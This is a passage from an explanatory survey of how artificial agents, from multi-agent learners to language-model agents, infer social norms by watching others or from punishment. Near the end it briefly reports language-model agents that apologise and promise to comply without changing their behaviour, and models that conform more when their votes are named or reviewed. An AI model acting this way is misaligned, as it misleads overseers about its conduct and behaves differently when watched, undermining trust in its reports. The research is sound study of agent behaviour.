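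## Can norms be inferred by watching how others behave?

The networks that classified moral cases and played robot football learned from situations that a person had already labelled with the right answer. A newcomer to a society has no such labels. For example, a visitor to a university might come to a lawn between the gate and the library, with no sign about walking on it. She sees several people walk round the lawn, one person cut across it, and somebody shout. She has to work out whether walking on the grass is prohibited or the grass is just wet.

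Inferring norms from others' behavior is called norm detection. Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which many independent programs or robots ("agents") share an environment, also call it norm identification. Giving each new agent a list of the norms is sometimes easier, but Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, point out that some norms are implicit, norms change, agents may lack a common vocabulary, and some agents may be malicious.

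Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues (2026), in *Norm mining, identification, and detection*, searched for computer science papers on the subject from 2009 to 2024 and found only 35 that met their criteria. They distinguish agents that watch others, agents that use trial and error, and agents that ask. Most of the methods rely on watching, probably because an agent that learns from being punished has to break norms to discover them.

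### Starting from a punishment

Bastin Tony Roy Savarimuthu, Stephen Cranefield and colleagues built observers that look for sanctions and then examine what happened before them. An observer can recognise a sanction without knowing the norms, much as a tourist who doesn't speak the language can tell that a policeman is writing somebody a ticket. For prohibitions, *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* uses association rule mining, a technique for finding items that often occur together, to pick out sequences of events as candidate norms. If littering comes before most of the scoldings in a park, "do not litter" becomes a candidate.

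Obligations are harder, because the cause of the sanction is something that did not happen. Savarimuthu and colleagues used the example of a restaurant where waiters scold customers who leave without tipping. The observer's input is a log of events, and the procedure has five steps:

1. Cut the log into episodes, each covering one customer's dealings with one waiter, such as "order, eat, pay, depart, scolding".
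2. Separate the episodes that contain a sanction from those that don't.
3. In the sanctioned episodes, find the sequences that occur often enough to pass a threshold, such as "pay, depart".
4. In the other episodes, find longer sequences that contain these, such as "pay, tip, depart". The extra event, tipping, is a candidate obligation.
5. Ask a nearby agent whether the candidate is really a norm.

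The last step is included because mining often leaves several candidate norms that fit the log equally well. It also means the method is not purely observational, since someone who knows the norm confirms the answer.

In the simulated restaurant, 25 customers tipped, 21 did not, and four waiters punished some of the non-tippers. An observer could have learned very little by counting tips, as barely more than half the customers left one. The observer singled out tipping in 5 per cent of its attempts when it examined one event before the sanction, and in 85 per cent when it examined five.

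Savarimuthu and colleagues also made the waiters stop punishing for a while. The agents gradually deleted the tipping norm, then learned it again after the punishments resumed. Deleting the norm is right if it has lapsed, but a norm can remain in force without punishment, as Malle and colleagues' definition allows. An agent that deletes such a norm whenever punishment pauses will offend people. Because the method detects enforcement, it cannot identify norms in a society where everyone complies.

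### Looking for what people avoid

*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes a method for learning norms from compliance instead. Oren and Meneguzzi first presented it in 2013. The observer needs a record of what other agents did and a plan library, which lists the ways of breaking each task into smaller ones. For example, one way to travel from Aberdeen to Paris is to fly to a third city and change planes.

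The observer uses the library to infer an agent's goal from its actions, the way a parser uses a grammar to work out the structure of a sentence. It then uses the library to generate all the other plans that would have achieved the same goal. Anything that appears in these alternatives but not in what the agent did may be prohibited, and anything that agents do every time may be obligatory. If travellers could change planes in London but never do, the observer concludes that they must not pass through London. It outputs a list of norms, each stating that z must or must not happen during task y.

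In the basic version, a single violation can mislead the observer, because an obligation that somebody ignores is permanently removed from the list. A second version counts the occasions that fit each candidate norm and those that don't, and accepts the candidate if the ratio is above a threshold.

Oren and Meneguzzi report no figures, but they mention an unpublished trial of a simpler version, in which agents drove around a simulated road network. When all the drivers complied, the program identified the places and manoeuvres that were obligatory or prohibited, but after only a few journeys it also produced many false obligations. This is to be expected, since people do many things on every journey without being obliged to, either because the alternatives are slower or because there are none, as when a river has only one bridge.

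The program can also infer prohibitions that don't exist. If norms close every road to a village, nobody is ever seen there, so the program treats the village itself as off limits. Oren and Meneguzzi say this does no harm in practice, because a driver who obeys the real norms could not get there anyway. The mistake would matter if someone used the program to learn the rules, for example to check whether they may land there by helicopter.

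They also acknowledge that their format cannot express contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another norm has been broken. An observer who saw only compliant people would not discover these anyway. For example, if no phone ever rings in a library, the observer cannot learn that a reader whose phone rings should leave.

### Weighing compliance against violation

Savarimuthu's method needs violations, and Oren and Meneguzzi's works best without them. The 2016 paper, on which all of them collaborated with Cranefield, combines both kinds of evidence. For each candidate norm n, the program keeps the odds of n against the hypothesis that there are no norms, written ∅. After each new observation D, it updates them:

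O(n | D) = O(n) × p(D | n) / p(D | ∅)

O(n) is the odds before the observation. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation if the norm holds divided by its probability if there are no norms.

Suppose the visitor at the gate starts with odds of 1 to 20, or 0.05, that the lawn is off limits. She thinks people take the detour with probability 0.9 if the norm holds and 0.5 if it doesn't, so each detour she sees multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The odds are 0.09 after one detour and about 0.94, or almost even, after five. Somebody then walks straight across, which has probability 0.1 if the norm holds and 0.5 if it doesn't. This divides the odds by five, to about 0.19, and offsets nearly three detours.

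The program uses odds because the candidate norms overlap. If there are only two routes to the library, "keep off the lawn" and "take the path" require the same behaviour, so both can be true and the candidates' probabilities need not add up to one. Comparing each candidate separately with ∅ avoids this problem.

Cranefield and colleagues derive the likelihoods from a simple model of how people choose. If an agent decides to comply, it picks at random among the routes that respect the norm; otherwise it picks at random among all the routes. With two routes and a compliance rate of 80 per cent, the probability of a detour is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which is the visitor's figure.

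Sanctions add a second likelihood ratio. In the experiments, other agents noticed 99 per cent of violations and punished 99 per cent of those they noticed, and every step carried a 1 per cent chance of an unrelated punishment. On these figures, a shout just after the shortcut is about 98 times as likely if the norm holds as if it doesn't, so it would raise the visitor's odds from 0.19 to about 18.5. Silence would divide them by about 50. If only one violation in ten were punished with a shout, a shout would still multiply the odds by about 11, but silence would barely change them. A learner that overestimates how strictly people enforce their norms will therefore dismiss real norms too quickly.

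Cranefield and colleagues tested the learner on a randomly generated network of 35 points. Seven norms restricted how agents could travel through it, for example by banning them from a certain point or requiring them to go from one point directly to another. The learner watched other agents' journeys and then planned its own, obeying the candidate norms with the highest odds. Here, precision is the share of the learner's plans that complied with the real norms, and recall is the share of all compliant plans that the learner would use. The table gives both as percentages after 20 journeys.

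| Chance that an agent ignores the norms | Bayesian odds | Mining events before sanctions | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 / 96 | 45 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| 30% | 67 / 85 | 5 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 62 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 100% | 57 / 74 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The Bayesian method is clearly the best of the three, but about a third of its plans still broke a norm. When violations were rare, its precision rose only from 63 per cent after one journey to 65 after twenty, while its recall rose from 43 to 96. So in that condition, watching mostly taught the learner to stop avoiding harmless routes. In the bottom row, nobody was trying to comply, and the useful evidence came from the sanctions.

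The comparison's design also favoured the Bayesian method, because the simulated agents chose their routes by the same procedure that the learner's model assumed, and the norms were written in the language it uses. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge the shared language but consider the comparison valid because they measured behaviour rather than the exact norms. They say the rival methods failed because they inferred many more norms and so ruled out every permitted route. That explanation fits plan recognition, which ended with 25 to 27 norms against the Bayesian method's 18, but not the mining method, which ended with 8 to 17.

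### When a habit looks like a norm

The visitor's calculation goes wrong if the lawn is waterlogged. If people would then take the detour 90 per cent of the time without a norm, the same compliance rate means they would take it 98 per cent of the time with one. Each detour should therefore multiply the odds by only about 1.09, and five should bring them to 0.08. If she doesn't know about the water, she will still arrive at odds of 0.94. Her arithmetic is correct, but she is wrong about what people would do without a norm, and seeing more detours will make her more confident without correcting that mistake.

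People seem to infer norms from behavior partly by considering what others want. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) models an observer who treats both norms and individual desires as possible causes of an action and infers the two together. For example, someone who walks round the lawn may be obeying a rule or may like the flower bed on the far side. The paper sets aside mere statistical regularities, because an observer can learn those directly.

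The three versions of this model had correlations of 0.91 to 0.94 with participants' judgments of whether a norm was present, so the experiment supports the general approach more strongly than the choice of version. Because the scenarios used familiar norms, many participants were certain that the norm existed before they saw anyone act. This made it hard to measure how they learned from compliance, but easier to see them lose confidence after a violation. It also suggests how much people rely on what they already know. Cranefield and colleagues' program, by contrast, gives every candidate norm the same starting odds, whether it is "keep off the grass" or "always visit the bicycle shed".

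A stricter test is to compare the norm with a model that has learned people's habits. *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database* (Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield, 2020) applies norm mining to sequences of events between pairs of countries, taken from a large record of political events. According to Alcaraz and colleagues, a model that combined norms with probabilities explained the events better than a purely probabilistic one. This is one of the few tests on data from human society. But the better fit does not establish that the countries regarded the pattern as binding, because states may also respond to each other in regular ways out of self-interest.

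### Ignorance and disagreement

A visitor to a university who has seen nothing might put the chance that a norm exists at 50 per cent, and so might one who has watched for a year and found that half the people there follow it. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle used Dempster-Shafer theory to distinguish these situations. In this theory, evidence can support a norm, support its absence, or remain uncommitted. The result is an interval whose lower end is the support for the norm and whose upper end is that support plus the uncommitted evidence.

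With no evidence, the interval is [0, 1]. Suppose a porter, whom the visitor trusts to degree 0.6, behaves as though the lawn were off limits. The theory assigns 0.6 to the norm and leaves 0.4 uncommitted, so the interval becomes [0.6, 1]. Then a student she trusts equally behaves as though the lawn were not off limits. Dempster's rule multiplies the two sets of numbers, discards the contradictory part (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) and rescales the rest. The interval is now about [0.38, 0.63]. With five porters and five students, it shrinks to roughly [0.497, 0.503].

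A wide interval is a reason for the visitor to keep watching. A narrow one around the middle suggests that more of the same evidence won't help, and that the visitor should ask whether the norm depends on the person or the context. For example, students might be allowed to walk on the grass after their exams. Alcaraz and colleagues describe the algorithm as learning norms separately for different contexts. A Bayesian could draw the same distinction without Dempster-Shafer theory by replacing the single probability with a distribution over the share of people who accept the norm. This distribution would be flat at first and peak sharply at one half after the year of watching.

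### Searching a larger space of rules

The list of candidate norms can be long: Cranefield and colleagues' program tests every norm in a small language, which means more than 2,000 candidates even on a network of 35 points. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) replaces the list with a probabilistic grammar, which is a set of rules with probabilities for building norms out of smaller parts. The program searches by Markov chain Monte Carlo. It makes a random change to one candidate and keeps the change if the new version explains the observations better, and sometimes even if it doesn't. Over a long run, it spends most of its time on the most probable candidates, so nobody has to list every candidate. Cranefield and Dhiman applied the method to a task for a simulated robot arm. The programmer still supplies the vocabulary, so a grammar with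 no word for "staff" would miss the library's exemption, just as a fixed list would.

The number of possible combinations is an even bigger problem, because a society usually has several norms at once. With 68 candidates, there are 2⁶⁸ possible sets, about 300 billion billion. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), agents learn from such a list while playing a Markov game, in which the agents' combined actions at each step change the environment and determine each agent's reward. The agents estimate the probability of each rule separately, as if it were the only norm, which reduces the task to 68 updates per observation.

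The agents gather apples beside a river. Apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Some agents look like farmers and others like cleaners, and parts of the orchard belong to particular agents. A prohibition in this world consists of a type of action and a forbidden result, such as moving onto a square that contains apples and belongs to someone else. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, if the river is more than 30 per cent dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

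The learner assumes that everyone else knows the norms and tries to obey them while pursuing their own interests. For each candidate norm, it calculates how valuable every available action would be to an agent bound by it, and treats more valuable actions as more probable. An agent that walks past apples it could easily have eaten therefore provides evidence of a prohibition. The learner also avoids mistaking some habits for norms, because behaviour that serves an agent's own interests needs no norm to explain it.

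In an experiment without sanctions, one newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. Within 300 steps it had learned most of the norms, whereas Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say that methods without an explicit model of the environment need millions. The exception was a farmer's duty to pay a cleaner in apples. Farmers had to run after their cleaners to pay them and often failed. The newcomer took these failures as evidence that the duty didn't exist, and its average confidence in this norm reached only 0.4.

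The learner also accepted many false norms. By the end it had found 83 per cent of the real norms, but only 32 per cent of the norms it accepted were real. These averages imply that it accepted about four real norms and nine false ones. A quarter of the way through, 47 per cent of the accepted norms had been real, so further observation added false norms faster than real ones. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, just 6 per cent of the norms the learner had accepted by the end were real.

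Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan could see what had gone wrong by reading the false rules. One prohibited moving whenever the river was more than 55 per cent dirty. The cleaners never let it get that dirty, so nobody had ever been seen moving in those conditions. Others were near-duplicates. A learner that evaluates each rule separately can't account for the fact that a rule about 30 per cent dirt already explains the evidence for one about 40 per cent.

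Nearly all the systems described so far learn statistically but produce a sentence or formula with a number attached. A person can check, correct or delete it, which is an advantage over Guarini's and Boella's trained networks. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan argue that norms need such a form because they would otherwise be hard to combine, extend to new cases, or debate.

In a longer experiment with populations of learners, novices replaced old agents that "died". Prohibitions survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations died out, and even lifespans of 600 steps did not reliably preserve them. Obligations applied to particular roles, so a novice had fewer agents to learn from. The agents also chose again every ten steps which uncertain norms to follow, so they abandoned obligations halfway through.

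In another run, three learners started with no norms and gradually converged on a shared set, including many norms that had no useful function. In an established society, a false norm is a mistake about what other people require. If all the agents are learners and act on the same mistake, each sees the others obeying the rule, and it becomes a real regularity that newcomers will learn. Whether it also becomes a norm depends on the definition. It would not by Malle and colleagues' standard, because nobody in this simulation demands that others comply.

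### What observation leaves open

Better statistics won't remove all of these errors. Alcaraz and colleagues conclude that detecting prohibitions without enforcement is "fundamentally underdetermined from behavior alone", meaning that different sets of norms can fit the same behaviour equally well. The visitor has never seen anyone climb onto the library roof, recite poetry at the gate or walk backwards round the lawn. The first is probably prohibited and the others probably aren't, but the observations are the same for all three. An agent in a very small environment might assume that whatever nobody does is prohibited, but in a large environment this assumption would rule out almost everything.

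Observers can also misjudge whom a norm applies to and how long it lasts. An observer who sees only a few people may mistake one person's habit for a group rule, or miss that two groups have different rules. When norms change, a learner that counts frequencies can be slow to catch up. If many learners of the same kind join a society at once, they may copy one another's early behaviour and slow the discovery of new norms further.

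Alcaraz and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Dell'Anna and colleagues that inferring norms can also be computationally hard. It is NP-complete to find even one conditional norm with a deadline, such as the cleaner's duty, that correctly sorts a set of behaviours already marked as acceptable or unacceptable. This means that no known method solves every such problem in a reasonable time as the problems grow. Practical problems may be easier than the worst case, but programs that search for exact rules will generally need shortcuts, such as treating each rule separately.

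The experiments so far show little about how well the methods would work outside a simulation. Of the 35 studies, six had no experimental results and 13 used toy examples, such as small worlds with a handful of possible actions. None learned from audio or video. Most of the methods need somebody to first convert the scene into a list of events such as "pay" and "tip", whereas a person watching has to decide for herself whether a shout was a reprimand or a greeting.

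### Language models as newcomers

Only two of the 35 studies used large language models, which can propose a norm in ordinary words without a predefined list or grammar. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models can learn norms by joining a community. Each model controlled a newcomer in a small grid world, such as a café or a clothes shop, with five to nine other agents. Each world had a hidden norm, and any agent that broke it received a red cross that everyone could see. The 50 norms, such as queuing in a particular shape or leaving by a particular door, were deliberately arbitrary so that models couldn't recall them from their training data.

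The newcomer had 200 steps to pursue its own errands, watch the others and keep a written statement of what it thought the norm was. It then had to act on its final statement in new situations, without further learning. Li and colleagues counted a trial as a success only if the newcomer finished its task without any violation. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3 per cent of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0 per cent. Four smaller models succeeded in 3.3 per cent or less.

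These failures were mainly failures to detect the norm. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose from 44.0 to 90.7 per cent, so it could usually apply a norm it knew. Human players reached 88 per cent, but this figure is based on the best performance on each norm. It therefore shows that the norms could be learned, not how well a typical person would do.

The models were fairly good at distinguishing norms from irrelevant habits. Li and colleagues chose eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored perfectly, then gave all the other agents an extra behaviour that nobody enforced. The model never mistook this behaviour for the norm, and it kept its perfect score on six of the eight.

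They were much worse at using compliance to reject a wrong idea. In one trial, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents had to keep more than six squares away from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule, and none received a cross. The odds formula would have lowered the rule's probability after each of these moves, but the model kept the rule until it received a cross itself.

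The models' stated beliefs typically improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after seeing others comply. Most human players said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. Li and colleagues also trained a small model on some of the norms and tested it on other norms of the same type. Its success rate rose from zero to 13.7 per cent at best, but it still hardly changed its beliefs in response to what other agents did.

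## Can agents learn norms from reward and punishment?

In the norm-learning game, language models changed their beliefs most after receiving a penalty themselves. Reinforcement learning relies on this kind of experience. An agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that can be negative. Its policy, usually a neural network, converts each observation into a probability for every available action. The training program then adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to more reward more probable. Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. The agent has to find the right action by trial and error, without labels like those Guarini gave his moral cases.

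Suppose a delivery robot gains 2 points for the time it saves by cutting across the university lawn and loses 10 points whenever a porter stops it. If porters stop it on 30 per cent of crossings, a crossing earns 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1 point on average, and the robot learns to go round. It now behaves as though it had the norm "keep off the grass". But the norm exists only as a disposition, in that the weights give crossing a low probability whenever the camera shows lawn ahead. The robot would learn the same policy if no porter ever stopped it but it lost 3 points after each crossing for cleaning off mud. And if porters start to stop it on fewer than one crossing in five, the average reward for crossing becomes positive, and a robot that is still learning will go back to it.

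### Conventions from repeated play

Agents can also settle on a common practice through learning. Sen and Airiau (2007), in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, asked whether a whole population would converge if each agent learned only from its own encounters with changing partners. They focused on games where several joint choices are equally good, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on.

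In a follow-up, *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions*, the same group (Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau) placed 225 simulated drivers on a grid. When two drivers met, each earned 4 points if they chose the same side and lost 1 point if they didn't. The researchers considered a norm to have emerged once the average payoff reached 3.5, which means the drivers chose the same side in 90 per cent of meetings. The populations reached this threshold, settling on left and right about equally often. Drivers who met only their nearest neighbours agreed sooner than drivers who met everyone, even though local groups could have formed rival conventions. One driver who always kept right did not affect the speed of agreement, but two or more increased it.

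### Learning what the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that can disapprove of each other, which the drivers could not do. Each agent can "zap" any other within range. One zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards deducts 10 points from its score and removes it from the game for a while. Whenever one agent has another in range, zapping counts as disapproval and not zapping counts as approval. Every agent receives a record of all these occasions, including what the potential punisher saw.

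From this record, each agent trains a classifier, a second neural network that looks at a single image and estimates how likely the group is to punish the agent in it. The classifier then changes the rewards for punishing:

- An agent that zaps someone earns a bonus if its classifier puts the chance of punishment at 50 per cent or more.
- If the classifier puts the chance lower, the agent pays a penalty twice as large as the bonus.
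- An agent that holds fire gets nothing either way.

There is no bonus for obeying. Agents learn to comply because zaps hurt, and the bonus makes the zaps consistent enough to learn from.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agents in two games. In one, agents eat red, green and blue berries. A colour grows faster the more of the field it occupies, so everyone gains if they all plant the same one. But half of the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green, and each agent does better by eating while others plant. In the other game, apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. Agents take on the colour of whatever they last planted or cleaned, and those that have only been eating are grey, so free-riders are easy to spot.

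Groups of agents with the classifier coordinated better and earned more in both games than groups using the same learning algorithm without it, even after subtracting what they lost to punishment. The number of zaps was about the same in the berry game and higher in the cleaning game, so the improvement didn't come from less fighting. Instead, more of the zaps hit agents that planted the wrong colour or nothing at all. Which colour became the right one depended largely on chance. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers, because early random behaviour happened to favour it and the classifiers amplified the pattern.

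These agents learned the content of a norm that nobody had chosen for them, but the designers built in the motive to enforce it. The classifier processes only one image at a time, so it can learn only norms whose violations are visible in a single image.

### How a pointless rule helped

Because those groups developed their own norms, the experiment couldn't isolate how a norm's content affects learning. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) chose the norms in advance and varied their content.

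The agents forage in groups of eight for berries worth 4 points each. Pink berries are poisonous. An agent that eats one gets only 1 point from each further berry, but this starts 100 steps later. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it struggles to learn which one harmed it. Agents can also fire a beam, which makes the shooter lose 20 points and the target 35. Eating a taboo berry marks an agent with a different colour, which all the others can see but it can't. An agent that shoots a marked agent gains 15 points instead of losing 20.

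Köster and colleagues compared three conditions: no taboos, a taboo on the poisonous berry, and a condition that added a taboo on a harmless berry, which they call a "silly rule".

The agents never learned to avoid the poison without taboos, but they did with either set of taboos. Their groups eventually earned more than the groups without taboos, although each justified punishment reduced the group's combined score by a net 20 points. Adding the silly rule raised earnings further, but only in the middle of training. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, groups with the silly rule earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correction for the ten comparisons.

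Their explanation is that punishing is a general skill, whereas complying is specific to each rule. To punish, an agent has to learn to notice a marked agent, approach it and aim, whatever the offence. A second taboo creates more offenders to practise on, so the group becomes good at punishing sooner. Punishment then follows an offence more quickly and reliably, which makes it easier to learn which berries to avoid.

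The order of events fits this account. Punishments of marked agents first rose, then fell as the agents ate fewer taboo berries. Among the 15 populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more often early on spent much less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). Among populations with both taboos, the correlation was −0.39, which could be due to chance.

Köster and colleagues also removed agents from training, stopped their learning and put each one in an otherwise empty room with a single berry or a marked agent. Agents that had trained with the silly rule avoided the poison more and punished more readily, so the difference was in the agents themselves and not only in the other agents around them. But some populations may learn everything faster, which would produce the same correlations. A more direct test would give agents extra practice at punishing without adding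 a second taboo.

The term "silly rule" comes from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), which proposes a different benefit. In its simulations, groups with many silly rules that placed little burden on their members were less likely to collapse when those members wrongly lost confidence that others would punish violations.

### Language models that agree on a name

A population of language models can reach a convention without any change to their weights, because their prompts can include a record of past encounters. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with the naming game. Two of 24 agents are repeatedly paired at random, and each picks a letter from the same list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt contains its last five encounters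 and an instruction to maximise its own points, but doesn't mention that the agent belongs to a group.

With all four models tested, the whole population came to use one letter. The winning letter varied between runs, but some letters won more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference in their first choice. When Llama 3.1 agents could choose only Q or M, they picked M 50.8 per cent of the time at first and 56.3 per cent of the time by their third encounter. This increase came from how they reacted to their own history. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. As more agents lean towards M, each agent is more likely to succeed with it, and the preference grows.

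Flint Ashery and colleagues then took populations that had already agreed on a letter and added committed agents, which always used the rival letter. With enough committed agents, all the other agents switched. The share required ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a population of 48) to 67 per cent (a majority), depending on the model and on which letter was established. These extremes are not strictly comparable, because the model with the 2 per cent threshold played in a larger population and remembered only three encounters. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25 per cent.

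Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the agents might be reproducing material about such games from their training data. They described the game to 14 models. Most identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, though fewer predicted that the group would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also argued that the program makes convergence trivial, because it narrows an agent's options to the last word that matched.

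In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that the models mistook the game for one against a single opponent. If every pair had stuck to its first success, as the models advised, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed. A memorised script also wouldn't explain why some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned an established letter without any committed agents. The reply is convincing about the group, since an agent that recognises the game still can't predict which letter will win. Individual agents may still try to match because their training text presented matching as sensible.

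A later experiment, *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), removed the explicit rewards, and a population of GPT-4o agents still settled on one name, so a stated payoff is not essential. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) varied the size of the population. Anagnou and Salge (2026), summarising the results in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, write that the collective preference strengthens as the population grows, until every run that reaches agreement ends with the same word. The population size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words. The larger populations were made up of simpler simulated agents using choice probabilities taken from the language models.

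### Norms stored as sentences

An agent in the naming game has no reason to think a partner who picks another letter has done wrong. In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024) designed agents that can state a norm and rebuke somebody for breaking it. Ten agents run by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 spent two simulated days around a café. Three of them, the "norm entrepreneurs", started with norms of their own and a goal of spreading them.

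Each norm is a sentence, such as "no smoking indoors", with a label for whether it describes what people usually do or what they ought to do, and a score from 1 to 100 for its importance. An agent that sees someone violate one of its norms can start a conversation about it. The other agent extracts any norm from the conversation, checks it against the norms it already has, and stores it if it doesn't duplicate or conflict with any of them. From then on, the program includes the norm in the prompts that the agent uses to plan its day and choose its actions.

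In all five runs, every agent had adopted and was obeying the norms against indoor smoking and noise by the end of the second day. Tipping also became a norm, but it took longer, and half the agents had initially opposed it. One smoker, Carlos, apologised and put out his cigarette when another agent complained, then lit up in the café 12 minutes later. After a second rebuke he stored the norm, and the next day he reminded someone else of it.

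Ren and colleagues' setup made these norms easier to adopt. All three entrepreneurs favoured the rules on smoking and noise, the prompts told agents to consider their stored norms, and the underlying models' training data presumably included a lot of text about smoking bans. An arbitrary norm, like those that Li and colleagues used, would be a harder test. Anyone can read the norms Carlos accepted and delete them, as with the statistical learners' written rules. The importance scores are less useful. Human evaluators noticed that most were between 80 and 100, so the scores help little when two norms conflict.

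Carlos's first apology also illustrates a problem in measuring these systems. Anagnou and Salge warn that language-model agents may apologise and promise to change without changing what they do. The researchers recommend using the agents' actions to judge whether a norm exists.

### Is avoiding punishment the same as following a norm?

H. L. A. Hart distinguished being obliged to do something from having an obligation to do it. A man who hands his money to a gunman is obliged to do so, but he has no obligation to. According to Hart, people who accept a rule treat any breach, including their own, as grounds for criticism. The robot that goes round the lawn because of the porters is more like the gunman's victim than like someone who accepts a rule.

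Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, defines normativity by three kinds of behaviour rather than by acceptance: compliance, enforcement and commentary. Vinitsky's and Köster's agents comply and enforce, and Ren's agents also comment. But a behavioural definition can be too broad. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* discusses whether compliance alone would be enough. If so, fruit flies might qualify, because females copy one another's preference for males of a certain colour. Requiring enforcement excludes the flies but not the reinforcement learners, even though they enforce norms only because the designers reward them for it.

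One way to test this dispute is to measure how much compliance depends on reward. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests this as a measure of intrinsic motivation, while allowing that people can follow social norms for purely instrumental reasons. Köster's agents seem to do well by this measure, because they avoided taboo berries even in an empty room, where nobody could punish them.

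There are two reasons to doubt that the agents had accepted the taboo. First, the mark stays on an agent after it has eaten, so during training a berry eaten in private could still lead to punishment later, and it was prudent to avoid the berry even when alone. Second, the agents had stopped learning, so the test could not show what would happen if punishment ended and learning continued. The payoffs suggest that they would start eating taboo berries again. A berry earns 4 points and a punishment takes away 35, so a harmless taboo berry becomes worth eating once others punish fewer than about one offence in nine. The agents would probably go back to eating the poisonous berry too, since agents without a taboo never learned to avoid it.

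Agents that relapse when rewards and punishments stop may still have had a norm. Anagnou and Salge propose removing the agents' ability to reward and punish one another and checking whether the common behaviour disappears. If it does, the group was actively maintaining it. If it persists, it may still be a norm that the group used to enforce and its members have internalised. This test can separate norms from habits that the surroundings produce, such as everyone drinking at the only water source, but it doesn't show whether agents follow a norm out of fear or because they accept it.

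Successful punishment may also deprive learners of examples of misbehaviour. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training the classifiers partway through, because the gains in the cleaning game faded if the classifiers kept learning. They couldn't establish the cause, but the classifiers may have forgotten what misbehaviour looked like once nobody misbehaved and they received no new examples. Savarimuthu's observers similarly deleted the tipping norm when waiters stopped scolding. Freezing a classifier preserves what it has learned but prevents it from learning a new norm.

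Secrecy matters too. When each classifier learned only from the sanctions its own agent had witnessed, groups in the cleaning game still did better than those without classifiers, but not as well as with public sanctions. Neither experiment tested secret violations properly, because the agents' colours revealed any violation. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Bito and colleagues (2026) in which language models voted in a simulated meeting after hearing others argue for the opposite option. Five of the six models showed socially motivated conformity, conforming more when the ballot carried their names or counted towards a performance review. The models had no reward to lose, so they had probably acquired the tendency from human writing or later training.

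Punishment can communicate a norm as well as lower the recipient's payoff. *Punish and Voice* compared punishment, messages and the two together in a game where people contribute to a common fund, and found that punishment increases cooperation when it also signals a norm. A zap comes with no explanation, so the agent that receives it can learn only that something it did lowered its reward, and has to work out what from many similar experiences.

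### Does a convention need disapproval to be a norm?

Sen and Airiau called their agents' practice of driving on the same side of the road a norm. It isn't one by Malle and colleagues' standard, because no driver demands that others follow it. A later journal article by Airiau, Sen and Villatoro (2014) uses "conventions" in its title instead.

Anagnou and Salge's standard for a norm doesn't require disapproval. They count a common behaviour as a norm if the agents maintain it by affecting something that matters to one another, and if similar groups could have settled on something else. They argue that the naming game qualifies because each agent can raise or lower its partner's score and different runs end with different letters. They add that the experimenters made points matter by telling the agents to maximise them, so the game shows little about what norms language models would form on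 their own.

The naming game fits the first condition only loosely. Both agents choose at the same time, so neither reacts to the other's departure from the convention, and the rules impose the 50-point loss automatically. The second condition has odd results. The same word could be a norm in a small population but not in a large one that always converges on it, which Anagnou and Salge accept. The condition would also exclude a prohibition of murder if every society were bound to arrive at one. Unlike typical conventions, many norms are not arbitrary.

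Vinitsky's berry planters come closer to having a norm by either standard, because different groups settle on different colours and punish members who plant another. To come similarly close, the drivers would have to honk at a car on the wrong side of the road even when there was no danger of a collision.

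## What do language models learn about norms from text and human judgements?

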